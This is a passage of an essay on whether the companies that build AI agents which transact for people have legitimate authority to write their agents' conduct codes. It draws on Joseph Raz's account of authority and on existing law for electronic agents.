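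The maker might instead point to good results. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is normally legitimate for someone who would follow her own reasons better by obeying it than by judging for herself. A ban on hidden instructions could pass this test for nearly every trader. A rule for dividing 400 dollars between a café and a roaster is less likely to pass, because their interests conflict and knowing how to build models doesn't help the maker judge who deserves more. The maker may also be selling its services to one of them.

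American law has attributed electronic agents' contracts to their users for more than two decades, so Anthropic went too far when it wrote in April 2026 that the legal frameworks for models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet". But no statute settles how candid an agent must be about its owner's limit or how often it must consult the owner, so in practice makers will decide these things first. They could make their codes easier to accept by publishing them and letting outsiders help revise them. Even then, makers can't be voted out as legislators can, so a roaster that thought a code favoured cafés could only ask the company to change it.
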